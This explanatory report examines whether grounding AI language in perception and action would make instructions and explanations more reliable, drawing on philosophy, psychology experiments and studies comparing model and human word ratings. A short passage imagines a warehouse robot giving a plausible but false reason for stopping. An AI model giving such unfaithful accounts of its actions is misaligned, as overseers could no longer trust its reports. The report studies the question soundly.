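# Would grounding AI language in sensorimotor experience make instructions and explanations more reliable?

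## What the argument says and what grounding means

Sensorimotor grounding is a link between a word and internal states that a person or machine has learned by perceiving and acting. A child who has held cups, spilled them and drunk from them has such a link for the word "cup". Some researchers in AI and cognitive science argue that machines need this link too. They think an AI that learned words partly by seeing, touching and moving would interpret instructions more as people mean them and describe its own reasons more truthfully. The argument draws on an older debate in philosophy and psychology about where words get their meaning. That debate revived when chatbots that had learned only from text began to talk fluently about a world they had never perceived. "Grounding" has several other uses, but in this report the word alone means sensorimotor grounding.

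### The systems in question

The debate today mostly concerns neural networks, which are large sets of simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. A text-only model has learned only from writing, not from images, sound or action. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The network uses the vectors of the text so far to estimate how probable each possible next token is. Training compares that estimate with the token that came next and adjusts the connections to make that token more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that, as a result, tokens with similar contexts get vectors that lie close together. The vectors for "cup" and "mug" are close because people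 write similar sentences about cups and mugs.

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, which researchers call an activation. When people say that a model "represents" an object's colour, they usually mean that the colour can be recovered from a pattern in the model's activations.

A vision-language model learns from both images and text. In one common method, engineers train a network to match images with their captions, so that a picture and a fitting description get nearby vectors. Such a model has information about how cups look, but none from lifting them.

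A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements of a robot or vehicle. The Gradient's essay *Grounding Large Language Models in a Cognitive Foundation* describes a similar early robot system, Google's Robotics Transformer 1. Its engineers turned robot movements into tokens so that the kind of model that predicts the next word in a sentence could also predict the next movement in a demonstration.

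A robot can connect language to perception and movement and still be hard to interpret, depending on the method. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) places the methods on a spectrum. At one end, engineers write a formal representation of meaning and map sentences onto it, which keeps the meaning precise and makes interpretation and formal safety guarantees possible. At the other end, sentences map to high-dimensional vectors that translate directly into low-level control. These methods may generalise further, but they need more data and computing and lack the hand-written structure.

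### The symbol grounding problem

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Stevan Harnad, 1990) is the classic statement of why words might need a link to experience. Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. A standard example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. It could carry out a command to pick up a big red block in a simulated world, but only because Winograd had specified by hand what "red" and "block" corresponded to. Harnad asked how the meaning of the symbols could belong to the system itself, rather than depend on the people who read its output.

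Harnad illustrated the problem with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. An adult trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would find each unknown string of characters explained by other unknown strings, and could keep looking them up without learning what any of them means. Harnad called this task difficult. Codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts, but they could draw on a first language and experience of the world. He thought the task impossible for a learner who has no first language and must acquire Chinese from the dictionary. He argued that a purely symbolic machine is in this second position.

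His proposed solution has three layers. "Iconic" representations are internal copies of what objects project onto the senses, such as the many shapes that horses cast on the retina, and they are enough for judging whether two views are alike. "Categorical" representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else they might be confused with. The name "horse" attaches to these learned features and becomes a symbol that can be combined with others. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" this way, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight.

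Harnad required direct experience for only some words. Once enough words are grounded this way, the rest can get their meaning through descriptions that use them. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how large that starting vocabulary must be to keep the definitions from being circular.

The philosopher John Searle argued that adding a camera to a finished program would not make it understand language. In his Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and produces correct Chinese answers without understanding any of them. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts Searle's position that adding cameras and microphones gives the man "just more Chinese". Harnad agreed that picking out objects takes more work than attaching sensors to a symbol system, but he was more hopeful about robots.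 In *Language writ large* (2025), he points out that Searle could carry out a chatbot's program by hand but could not become a robot by carrying out its program, because sensing and moving are more than computation. On Harnad's account, having a sensor is not enough, because the system must have learned to pick out a word's referents from its own sensory input.

Language models work with vectors shaped by statistics rather than the arbitrary tokens of symbolic programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the grounding problem still arises, because vectors learned from text relate tokens only to other tokens. They retell a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which two castaways on separate islands exchange telegraph messages. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, then cuts in and answers both castaways. Bender and Koller expected the octopus,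 which has never encountered a coconut, to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that current language models often answer such questions plausibly. Those answers weaken the prediction that the octopus would give itself away, but leave open whether its messages mean anything apart from the castaways' reading of them.

### What else people call grounding

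Much confusion arises because "grounding" has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. The last is close to what engineers usually mean when they call a chatbot's answer "grounded", which Liu (2023) calls "source grounding" in *Grounding for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | A word and internal states learned by perceiving and acting | "Football" and the feel of kicking, the sight of a pitch, the sound of the ball |
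| Referential | A word or internal state and the thing it is about | "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understandings of the same exchange | A listener asks the speaker to rephrase an ambiguous request |
| Epistemic, or source | An answer and stored information | A chatbot looks up a document and bases its reply on it |

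An assistant that cites a company's files has source grounding, but it may have learned nothing from perception or action. It can also misread a request.

The difference between sensorimotor grounding and reference is less obvious. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that sensorimotor grounding links one internal state to another inside the same system, so something else must explain how the sensory state comes to be about a football. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that some text-only models can refer to things in the world, particularly after further training on human feedback. They say explicitly that they are not claiming such models understand language. One can accept their conclusion and still doubt that a text-only model will interpret an instruction as its user meant it.

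Relational grounding is the kind that text supplies most directly, but researchers disagree about how much it conveys. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that people's practice of referring to things leaves traces in the relations among their words, and that training may turn these traces into stable numerical relations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes the bolder proposal that the vector spaces of language models have the same structure as representations of the physical, mental and social world.

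Communicative grounding is work that speakers do together during a conversation. Two people can attach somewhat different meanings to the same word because they have seen and learned different things, and they discover the difference by asking, repeating and correcting. A robot with excellent perception still has to establish which mug its owner wants.

Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, treats grounding as a practical matter. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. It is useless to an English reader until a short bilingual text turns up, and then nearly all of its information becomes available at once. A short text is enough because the encyclopaedia's author and its reader both had words tied to the same world. Armstrong would ask what another agent's symbols track, and in which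 situations, rather than whether they are grounded.

### Who makes the argument, and how

The argument about instructions starts with what speakers leave out. Liu argues that people mention only what matters to them and omit the fine detail, because listeners can supply it from shared experience and feelings. On this strong view, people could not understand one another at all without that shared grounding. The Gradient essay, subtitled "How to Build Someone We Can Talk To", gives an example: a speaker who mentions pushing a table does not add that the things on it moved too. According to the essay, internet text rests on a human "cognitive foundation" of objects, places, causes and other people, which every writer assumes the reader has.

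The essay also describes two points where understanding can fail. Someone who hears "the table is on the table" has to imagine a scene and then work out what could happen in it. One listener might wrongly picture a spreadsheet lying on the furniture. Another might picture the furniture correctly but not know that tables can be moved. The essay argues that language models are very good at getting from words to the scene but weaker at reasoning forward to new conclusions. It predates the release of GPT-4's vision model, so its judgments concern an early generation of systems.

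Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, blame AI systems' strange mistakes on a lack of experience. In their example, captioning software from Fei-Fei Li's laboratory at Stanford described a tourist's photograph of a bronze horse and rider as a man riding a horse down a street. People laugh at the caption, they suggest, because they have played with toy animals, perhaps ridden a pony, and know that a live horse would not stand still on a pedestal. The software had learned from photographs, but they argue that harvesting pictures from the internet differs from gathering data by acting out of curiosity and correcting oneself by the results. One wrong caption is not enough to tell whether the cause was this lack of experience or something simpler, such as too few statues in the training set.

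Their remedy is developmental AI, meaning embodied systems that start with a few innate abilities and learn the rest by interacting with things and people, as children do. They want such systems to communicate and establish common ground, but they concede that existing ones have not surpassed the abilities of a pre-toddler.

The Gradient essay argues that not just any kind of experience would be enough. It warns that many different foundations could serve a machine, and that the less people guide a robot's learning, the more "alien" the result will be. It recommends a curriculum that begins with simple physical situations, such as one object supporting another, and moves on to abstract ideas later. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) suggests, as a direction for research, that systems that learn through continuous interaction with people could develop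 representations closer to human world models and values, which might make communication safer and more reliable.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have discussed a related training scheme in which a single model compresses sensory data and text into one shared internal space. The hope is that the word "dog" would then pick out dogs in the system's model of the world, whereas an image classifier might respond only to the texture of fur. A sentence describing what people want could then pick out states of the world to aim for. Even if this worked, the system might still pursue the wrong goal.

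In his recent work, Harnad is more puzzled than the others. He still denies that ChatGPT understands, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, but he says nobody can explain how it does so well without that grounding. One of his hunches is that verbal grounding depends on the direct grounding of the people who produced the text. Another is that language at such a scale contains regularities that help the model. His view is about understanding and does not by itself predict which instructions a text-only model will get wrong.

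The claim about explanations comes from a different source, Yoshua Bengio's *The Consciousness Prior* (2017). Bengio proposed a learning agent with a very large internal state, from which an attention mechanism selects a few elements at a time. The agent would use these elements to predict what comes next or to choose an action, and a fairly simple further step would turn them into a sentence. Bengio wrote that this would make it easier for the agent to put its high-level state into words, which would help with the common complaint that neural networks offer no explanations. He also expected the sentence to lose information. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The proposed agent does not need a body, and Bengio does not claim that what it says will be true.

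An explanation is plausible if it convinces a listener, and faithful if it names what actually caused the output. Suppose a warehouse robot stops and announces that a person stepped into its path. A person is standing there, so bystanders accept the explanation. If the robot really stopped because of glare on the floor, its explanation was plausible but unfaithful. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) draws a similar distinction, calling for robots' communication to be both coherent as language and faithful to what they see and do. The method it proposes trains a separate model to score how well a robot's stated sub-goals fit its camera images and subsequent movements, evidently because its designers did not expect a camera and an arm to guarantee that fit.

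### The five premises

The proponents rely on different parts of the argument. The steps below give the full argument, each with the kind of finding that would count against it.

1. The meanings of human words rest on sensorimotor experience. It would count against this if people who had never had some kind of experience, such as sight, used and understood the words for it much as everyone else does.
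2. Systems without that experience have different concepts. The contrary finding would be a text-only model whose activations sort colours, shapes and actions the way people sort them.
3. This difference causes systems to misunderstand instructions. If most misunderstandings came from missing context or ambiguous wording, and persisted where the concepts matched, the premise would lose its support.
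4. Grounded training removes the difference. Robots that had learned by acting, and yet grouped things in unfamiliar ways or misread instructions as often as comparable text-trained systems, would tell against it.
5. If the same representations drive a system's actions and its speech, its speech will report the causes of its actions. A counterexample would be a system that shares its representations in this way and still gives the same account of itself after an experimenter changes what caused the action.

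The first premise could mean that experience is necessary for acquiring a meaning, or that it is necessary each time the meaning is used. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022), in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, report a discussion at the Santa Fe Institute that illustrates the difference. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed to patients who remain conscious and keep thinking while certain drugs temporarily paralyse them. Another participant added that people with locked-in syndrome have written whole books by blinking, though they had developed their minds through earlier interaction with the world. These cases cast doubt on the claim that thought needs continuing movement, but not on the claim about acquisition, which is the one that matters for how engineers should train an AI.

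Premises 1 to 4 concern instructions, and they include an easily missed step from concept alignment (the degree to which a person and a system divide the world into the same categories) to doing what was asked. Premise 5 concerns explanations, and either part can hold without the other. A household robot might share its owner's categories and fetch the right mug every time, yet make up a reason for the route it took. A system can also lack a concept that an observer has and still give that observer accurate information. Armstrong imagines an agent that has no concept of cold but feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer who has noticed the pattern can correctly infer the cold from the two feelings.

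## What human speakers show about grounded language

The argument uses people as its model of a grounded speaker. Under premise 1, human meanings rest on sensorimotor experience, so people who lack a sense should have trouble with words for what that sense detects. Under premise 5, speakers who use the same representations to act and to talk report what caused their actions, so people should be good at explaining their own choices. Psychologists have studied both predictions for decades.

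### Do readers re-enact what they read?

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed in 1999 that the brain keeps traces of its own activity while a person sees, hears, touches and moves, and that understanding a word later means partly running that activity again, which psychologists call simulation. Someone who reads "hammer" would re-create a little of how a hammer looks, how heavy it feels and how it swings. Rival "amodal" theories hold that the brain translates sensory input into a separate, more language-like code and thinks in that code. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* describes the most radical form of the embodied view, in which understanding depends entirely on simulation and language itself has a marginal role. An amodal theorist can still agree that the concept originally came from experience. The two sides disagree about whether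 the brain must return to that experience each time it uses the word.

A 2004 brain-imaging experiment by Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller became standard evidence for simulation. Volunteers in a scanner silently read verbs for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". They also moved their tongue, fingers and feet so that the researchers could see which part of the motor cortex controlled each. The three kinds of verb activated different areas along the motor cortex, which were next to or overlapped the areas active during the matching movements.

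The action-sentence compatibility effect seemed to show the same link in behaviour. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked participants to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer "yes" by moving a hand either toward their body or away from it. People answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as a movement toward the body for "Art handed you the pen" or away from it for "You handed Art the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, just under 9% of the average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds.

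The effect did not replicate when Morey, Kaschak and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories for *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021). The team, which included both Glenberg and Kaschak, said beforehand that it would treat any effect under about 50 milliseconds as negligible. The laboratories had 1,278 participants in total after exclusions. None found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Native English speakers who heard a sentence about movement toward them took 1,928 milliseconds to begin a matching response and 1,929 to begin a mismatching one.

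Some embodiment researchers still think the effect may be real. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper from the field, points out that participants in almost every laboratory fell into two clusters, one with the expected effect and one with its reverse, so the average hid both. It also notes that the procedure was complicated because the direction of the response could change from trial to trial. But simulation theory had not predicted that a matching sentence would slow many people down, so this explanation needs its own experimental test. Even if the effect is real, it might come from single words. *Sentence-based mental simulations* observes that the sentences in such experiments often end in phrases like "to you", which could prompt a movement without any simulation of the whole event.

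Morey and colleagues wrote that their failed replication undermines one family of behavioural studies but has no clear implications for the brain-imaging results or for experiments that use other methods.

The brain-imaging results have a different weakness, because they would look much the same whether motor activity was part of understanding or only followed it. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that it might only follow. They compared it to Pavlov's dogs, which salivated when they heard a bell but didn't recognise the bell by salivating. In the same way, a reader could understand "kick" in an amodal code, and activity could then spread to the leg area because the two are so often active together.

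To decide between these accounts, researchers have to interfere with the motor system and see whether understanding suffers. At the Santa Fe workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, the psychologist Daniel Casasanto said that researchers had done this by disrupting motor areas with magnetic pulses through the skull, and that it impaired people's understanding of the relevant words. If this holds up generally, it would count against Mahon and Caramazza, but it would not show that understanding requires simulation. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* lists three possibilities: simulation may be necessary for understanding, it may help without being necessary, or it may do nothing. An impairment rules out only the last.

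### Colour words without colour vision

People blind from birth offer a more direct test of premise 1, because colour cannot be felt or heard. John Locke thought the outcome was obvious. He reasoned that a blind man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but think "yellow" meant their texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much people know about the appearance of animals they have never seen. Twenty adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers measured how closely the groups' piles agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical sorting and 0 means no relation. They also scored how easily sighted people put each feature into words, with higher scores when people needed fewer words and chose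 the same ones.

| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Blind participants knew, for example, that bats have a mammal's skin and a bird's shape. They did worst on colour, which is hard to work out this way because sheep, swans and polar bears are all white but have little else in common. Colour is also the easiest feature to describe, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people told them. However, a feature that is easy to describe is not necessarily described often. People may seldom have a reason to tell a blind friend that sheep are white.

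Blind people know a good deal about colour in general, as opposed to the colours of particular animals. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted participants to name a common colour of various things and to judge how likely two of the same thing were to match. Trott recounts in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that the blind participants agreed less on the particular colours but reasoned about matching just as sighted people did. Both groups expected two strawberries or two fire engines to share a colour more often than two pairs of trousers. The blind participants' explanations were coherent even when they had the colour wrong. Most sighted people said that polar bears are white for camouflage in the snow, while some blind people said that they are black to absorb heat.

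Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, found the same kind of reasoning about manufactured objects. They asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults how many colours various things were likely to have. Both groups expected a book of fairy tales to have more colours than an instruction manual, and fruit sweets to have more than painkillers. Sighted participants tended to mention the copies they owned. A blind participant explained that fairy tales are for children and colours catch a child's attention.

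Armin Saysani and colleagues at the University of Auckland studied how blind people relate colours to one another. Saysani's *How the Blind “See” Colour* (2017) used multidimensional scaling, which turns judgments of similarity into a map where similar things lie close together. In related work at Auckland, the maps of blind adults suggested that they organised colours as warm or cold. Adults who had lost their sight later in life produced much the same map as those who had never seen, although the researchers had expected them to resemble sighted people. In 2021, Saysani and two co-authors asked blind people to rate colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe, and their answers resembled those of sighted people.

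*Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early life also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered comparison of gestures and word descriptions, reports that blind and sighted people share substantial knowledge but differ in fine detail, especially about animals. The difference nearly disappears for things people handle. Blind participants gestured as readily as sighted ones for a banana, but less readily for animals and for objects too large to pick up.

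BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019) describes a brain-imaging study by Ella Striem-Amit, Alfonso Caramazza and others, in which blind people's brains processed colour words more like abstract words than like words for things they could touch. Caramazza has compared a blind person's grasp of "red" to anyone's grasp of "justice", which people learn by hearing and reading about it.

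These findings count against the strong form of premise 1, that each word needs its own sensory experience. They do not show that a speaker could manage without any sensory experience. Blind people touch, hear and move, so they have many grounded words from which to build the rest. This fits Harnad's theory, in which people can learn "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". A text-only model has no grounded words to build from, and no group of people is in a similar position.

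Blindness can also make an instruction harder to carry out without making it harder to understand. If someone asks a blind colleague for the red folder, she knows what the request means and that a blue folder would be wrong, but she can't tell unaided which folder is red. Because she knows this, she can ask, feel for a label or use a phone that names colours. A listener with a false belief about colour is more likely to make a mistake, because nothing prompts him to ask. For example, someone who thinks polar bears are black will confidently hand the wrong toy to a child who asks for a polar bear.

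Sak-Wernicka (2015), in *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, compared how well blind and sighted people recognised the intentions, feelings and beliefs of people talking naturally. The two groups interpreted the speakers differently. Sak-Wernicka found no deficit in the blind participants' language or ability to reason about other minds, and attributed the difference to information they could not get during the conversation. Some misunderstandings that seem to come from different concepts may therefore come from missing a glance or nod.

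### "Debt" and "fair"

Sighted people also use many words for things that nobody can perceive, such as debt. Trott cites the psychologists Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter, who used people's judgments of how abstract words are to calculate that any five words of speech have a 73% chance of including one at least as abstract as "idea". If understanding always meant simulating an experience, it is hard to say what a listener would simulate for "maybe" or "irrelevant".

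People may understand abstract things through metaphors from physical ones. They speak of Christmas approaching, as if time were space, and might think of a debt as a load to carry. Experiments on time support this idea, but Trott notes that many ordinary words, such as "fun" and "chance", do not fit it well. The philosopher Guy Dove sees an opposite puzzle for grounding theories, which he calls the "symbol ungrounding problem". Millhouse and colleagues report that he asked how people can so easily talk of a "body" of scientists or a "family" of technologies if the senses fix what those words mean. He answers that language, with its arbitrary links between sounds and meanings, gives people a tool for thinking beyond what they have sensed.

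Marina Bedny, who led much of the research on blindness, doubts that concepts begin with the senses, even in infancy. In a dissent published in *What we mean when we say semantic*, she argues that babies already have some abstract concepts, such as cause, agent and approximate number, and build on them through the senses, other people and language. On that view, the concept of debt could develop from ideas of agents, quantities and obligations, with little input from sight or touch.

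More sensorimotor experience would not settle every dispute about meaning. Two flatmates with perfect eyesight can disagree about whether a fair share of the rent means equal amounts or more for the larger bedroom. A robot told to divide something fairly would need to know which rule its owners accept, and it could not learn this by handling the goods. On the most plausible accounts, the sources of meaning vary from word to word. Trott describes a 2018 model that could use large collections of both text and images to predict which words people find similar. It did best on concrete words when it relied mainly on images, and best on abstract words when it relied mainly on text.

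### How well people explain themselves

Premise 5 concerns explanation, and human speakers have all that the argument asks for, including bodies, senses, and a lifetime of acting and talking about it. Yet in 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many cases in which people gave wrong reasons for what they had done. In one, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Stage magicians rely on the same weakness. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes "forcing", in which a magician steers a spectator to a particular option and the spectator reports having chosen freely.

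Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues found a starker case among patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. The researchers showed a chicken claw to only the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to only the right half. He then chose matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow, which the speaking half of his brain had not seen. Asked why he had pointed to the shovel, he said at once that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding report of reasons the speaker did not have. The evidence comes from a handful of unusual patients, so it shows that confabulation can happen but not how often it happens in people generally.

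Choice blindness experiments seemed to show how often people fail to notice that they are explaining a choice they didn't make. In the original study, by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in 2005, participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face in each pair and explained their choice. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that analyses of the wording found no significant difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. Later studies obtained similar results with consumer preferences and moral judgments.

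*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many of these people noticed the swap and kept quiet. The researchers ran the experiment on a computer and tracked participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and each had eight of their choices swapped. They objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, when the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had widened at swapped pictures whether or not they complained. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for them anyway.

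The result was less clear with black-and-white faces, which the original study also used. Participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, perhaps because strangers' faces are hard to remember. Some participants in the original study were therefore probably being polite, so its 87% figure does not measure the proportion of choices about which people are mistaken. This is little help to someone who must rely on an explanation, because they can't hear whether the speaker invented it out of politeness or was sincerely mistaken.

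The stocking and shovel cases show that people with full sensorimotor grounding sometimes give confident, false reasons for their actions, so grounding does not guarantee a faithful explanation. A defender of premise 5 can accept this, because the premise requires the same representations to drive both action and speech. In the split-brain patient they plainly did not, since the sight of snow moved his left hand but never reached the half of his brain that talks. His case even suggests that the defender is right that the connection between the cause of an action and the words about it is what matters. But having a body does not supply that connection, and the stocking case suggests that it can be missing in healthy people too.

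People also report many things about themselves accurately. Someone who says she sees a red light is nearly always right about what she sees. Even participants in the swapping experiments knew a good deal about their own minds. Grassi and colleagues found that they were more likely to object to a swap when they felt sure of their choice, and that after the first experiment they could say almost exactly how many times they had objected.

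People's explanations of their deliberate reasoning are also often reliable. A person who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head might get 340, then 68, then add them to reach 408. If she reports those steps, she is probably right, because she had to hold the 340 in mind to add to it. If asked how she knew that four sevens make 28, she could say only that the answer came to her. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people generally describe well what they are attending to as they work, but describe badly any causes that they never attended to or have since forgotten.

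Nisbett and Wilson thought that in those bad cases people fall back on common sense about why anyone would do such a thing. To support this, they described some of their experiments to outsiders and asked what would have influenced the participants. The outsiders gave much the same reasons as the participants had. A stranger could have guessed that a shopper would say she chose the stockings for their fine knit, but not that the woman doing the multiplication went by way of 340, when she might as easily have started from 24 times 10.

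## What text-trained models know about the sensed world

Unlike a blind person, a text-only model has no other senses to rely on, so if premise 2 is true, its concepts should differ from human ones. The difference should be largest for words like "coffee" and "kick", whose meanings seem to depend most on the senses and the body. To test this, researchers need a way to compare a person's concepts with a model's.

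### How to compare a person's concepts with a model's

Most comparisons of models with people start from large sets of human ratings, which psychologists call norms. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated almost 40,000 English words from 0 to 5 for how strongly they experience what the word refers to through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, which covers feelings inside the body such as hunger. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated about 5,500 words for other qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are. Researchers then give a language model the same words and nearly the same instructions.

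The simplest comparison takes one quality at a time, for example by checking whether the words that people rate highest for smell also get the model's highest ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means they tend to run in opposite directions. But words that score alike on one quality may not be similar overall. "Pasta" and "roses" both score high for smell, for example, but people don't see them as similar. To compare several qualities at once, researchers use representational similarity analysis, which treats each word's ratings as coordinates and compares the distances between words in the human ratings with those in the model's.

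Suppose, for example, that people rate "coffee" 5 for smell and 2 for hand action, "soap" 4 and 4, and "hammer" 0 and 5. The distance between coffee and soap is then √((5 − 4)² + (2 − 4)²), or about 2.2. Now suppose a model gives the same ratings, except that it rates soap 0 for hand action.

| Pair | Distance in people's ratings | Distance in the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and soap | 2.2 | 2.2 |
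| Soap and hammer | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Coffee and hammer | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Spearman's correlation, the usual measure for this purpose, depends only on the order of the distances. Coffee and soap are the closest pair in both the human and the model ratings, but the farthest pair differs, and that single swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Real studies make the same comparison with thousands of words and up to millions of pairs. Because only the order matters, rating every word one point too high would not lower a model's correlation.

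### Ratings by older and newer models

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The study tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which were trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were also trained on images. The ratings from the two OpenAI models date from May and June 2023, and all four models are now several generations old.

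The researchers first asked how strongly the models experienced each thing, but they kept getting replies that the models had no body, so they asked how strongly "human beings" experience it instead. The ratings are therefore predictions about people, and a good prediction does not require having had the experience. A blind person, for example, could predict that most people will rate "rainbow" high for sight.

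Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual raters less than the raters agreed with one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven qualities, such as pleasantness, that do not mention a sense or a body part. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

Agreement with people was less even when measured by the distances between words. For the OpenAI models, it was only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the non-sensorimotor qualities, but about 0.21 lower on bodily actions. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on the senses and no worse on actions. The sensory and motor gaps may therefore have different causes. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on action. People may seldom write down how their bodies move, or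 knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. Only the second would support the argument for grounding, because more detailed writing could fix the first problem.

Xu and colleagues also examined whether training on images had helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for qualities closely tied to sight, such as how easy a thing is to picture, as would be expected if image training had helped. How closely a quality was tied to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and for about 26% in the comparison between Gemini and PaLM.

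But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and OpenAI did not publish the details of its training. Something besides images must have contributed, because GPT-4 also did better on taste, which photographs do not record. GPT-3.5's taste ratings matched those of individual raters far less closely than the raters' matched one another, while GPT-4's matched them about as closely as the raters' did. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further evidence that such models do poorly on the senses and movement, but DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so the result also suggests that better training on text can make up for a lack of images.

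Newer models have closed much of the gap on the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 English nouns on 14 qualities, five of them sensory. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people across all 14. The paper estimates agreement between two panels of people at 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the model was either somewhat below the human level or almost at it.

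On the sensory qualities alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89, and some models trained only on text also did well. Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.73 with 70 billion. Qwen3 8B, another text-only model, scored 0.81, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a related model also trained on images, scored only 0.30. The two Qwen models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that training on images lowers scores, but images are evidently not necessary for a good score. The poor sensory ratings of 2023 therefore reflect the models of that year more than the limits of text.

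### Sensory information in word vectors

Even much simpler systems pick up sensory information from text. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from native Mandarin speakers and tried to predict them from ready-made word vectors. The vectors came from Chinese web pages and news, and each word had the same vector in every sentence. For each sense and body part, the researchers predicted the rating as a weighted sum of the numbers in the word's vector. They fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the words and tested them on the rest, rotating the held-out tenth until every word had a prediction.

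On average, people rated "breakfast" 4.5 for taste and 3.6 for sight, while the formula predicted 3.0 and 3.3. For "longing", it correctly predicted that feelings inside the body would be strongest. The correlation with people's ratings averaged 0.62 across all the senses and body parts, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. The distances between words correlated at 0.54.

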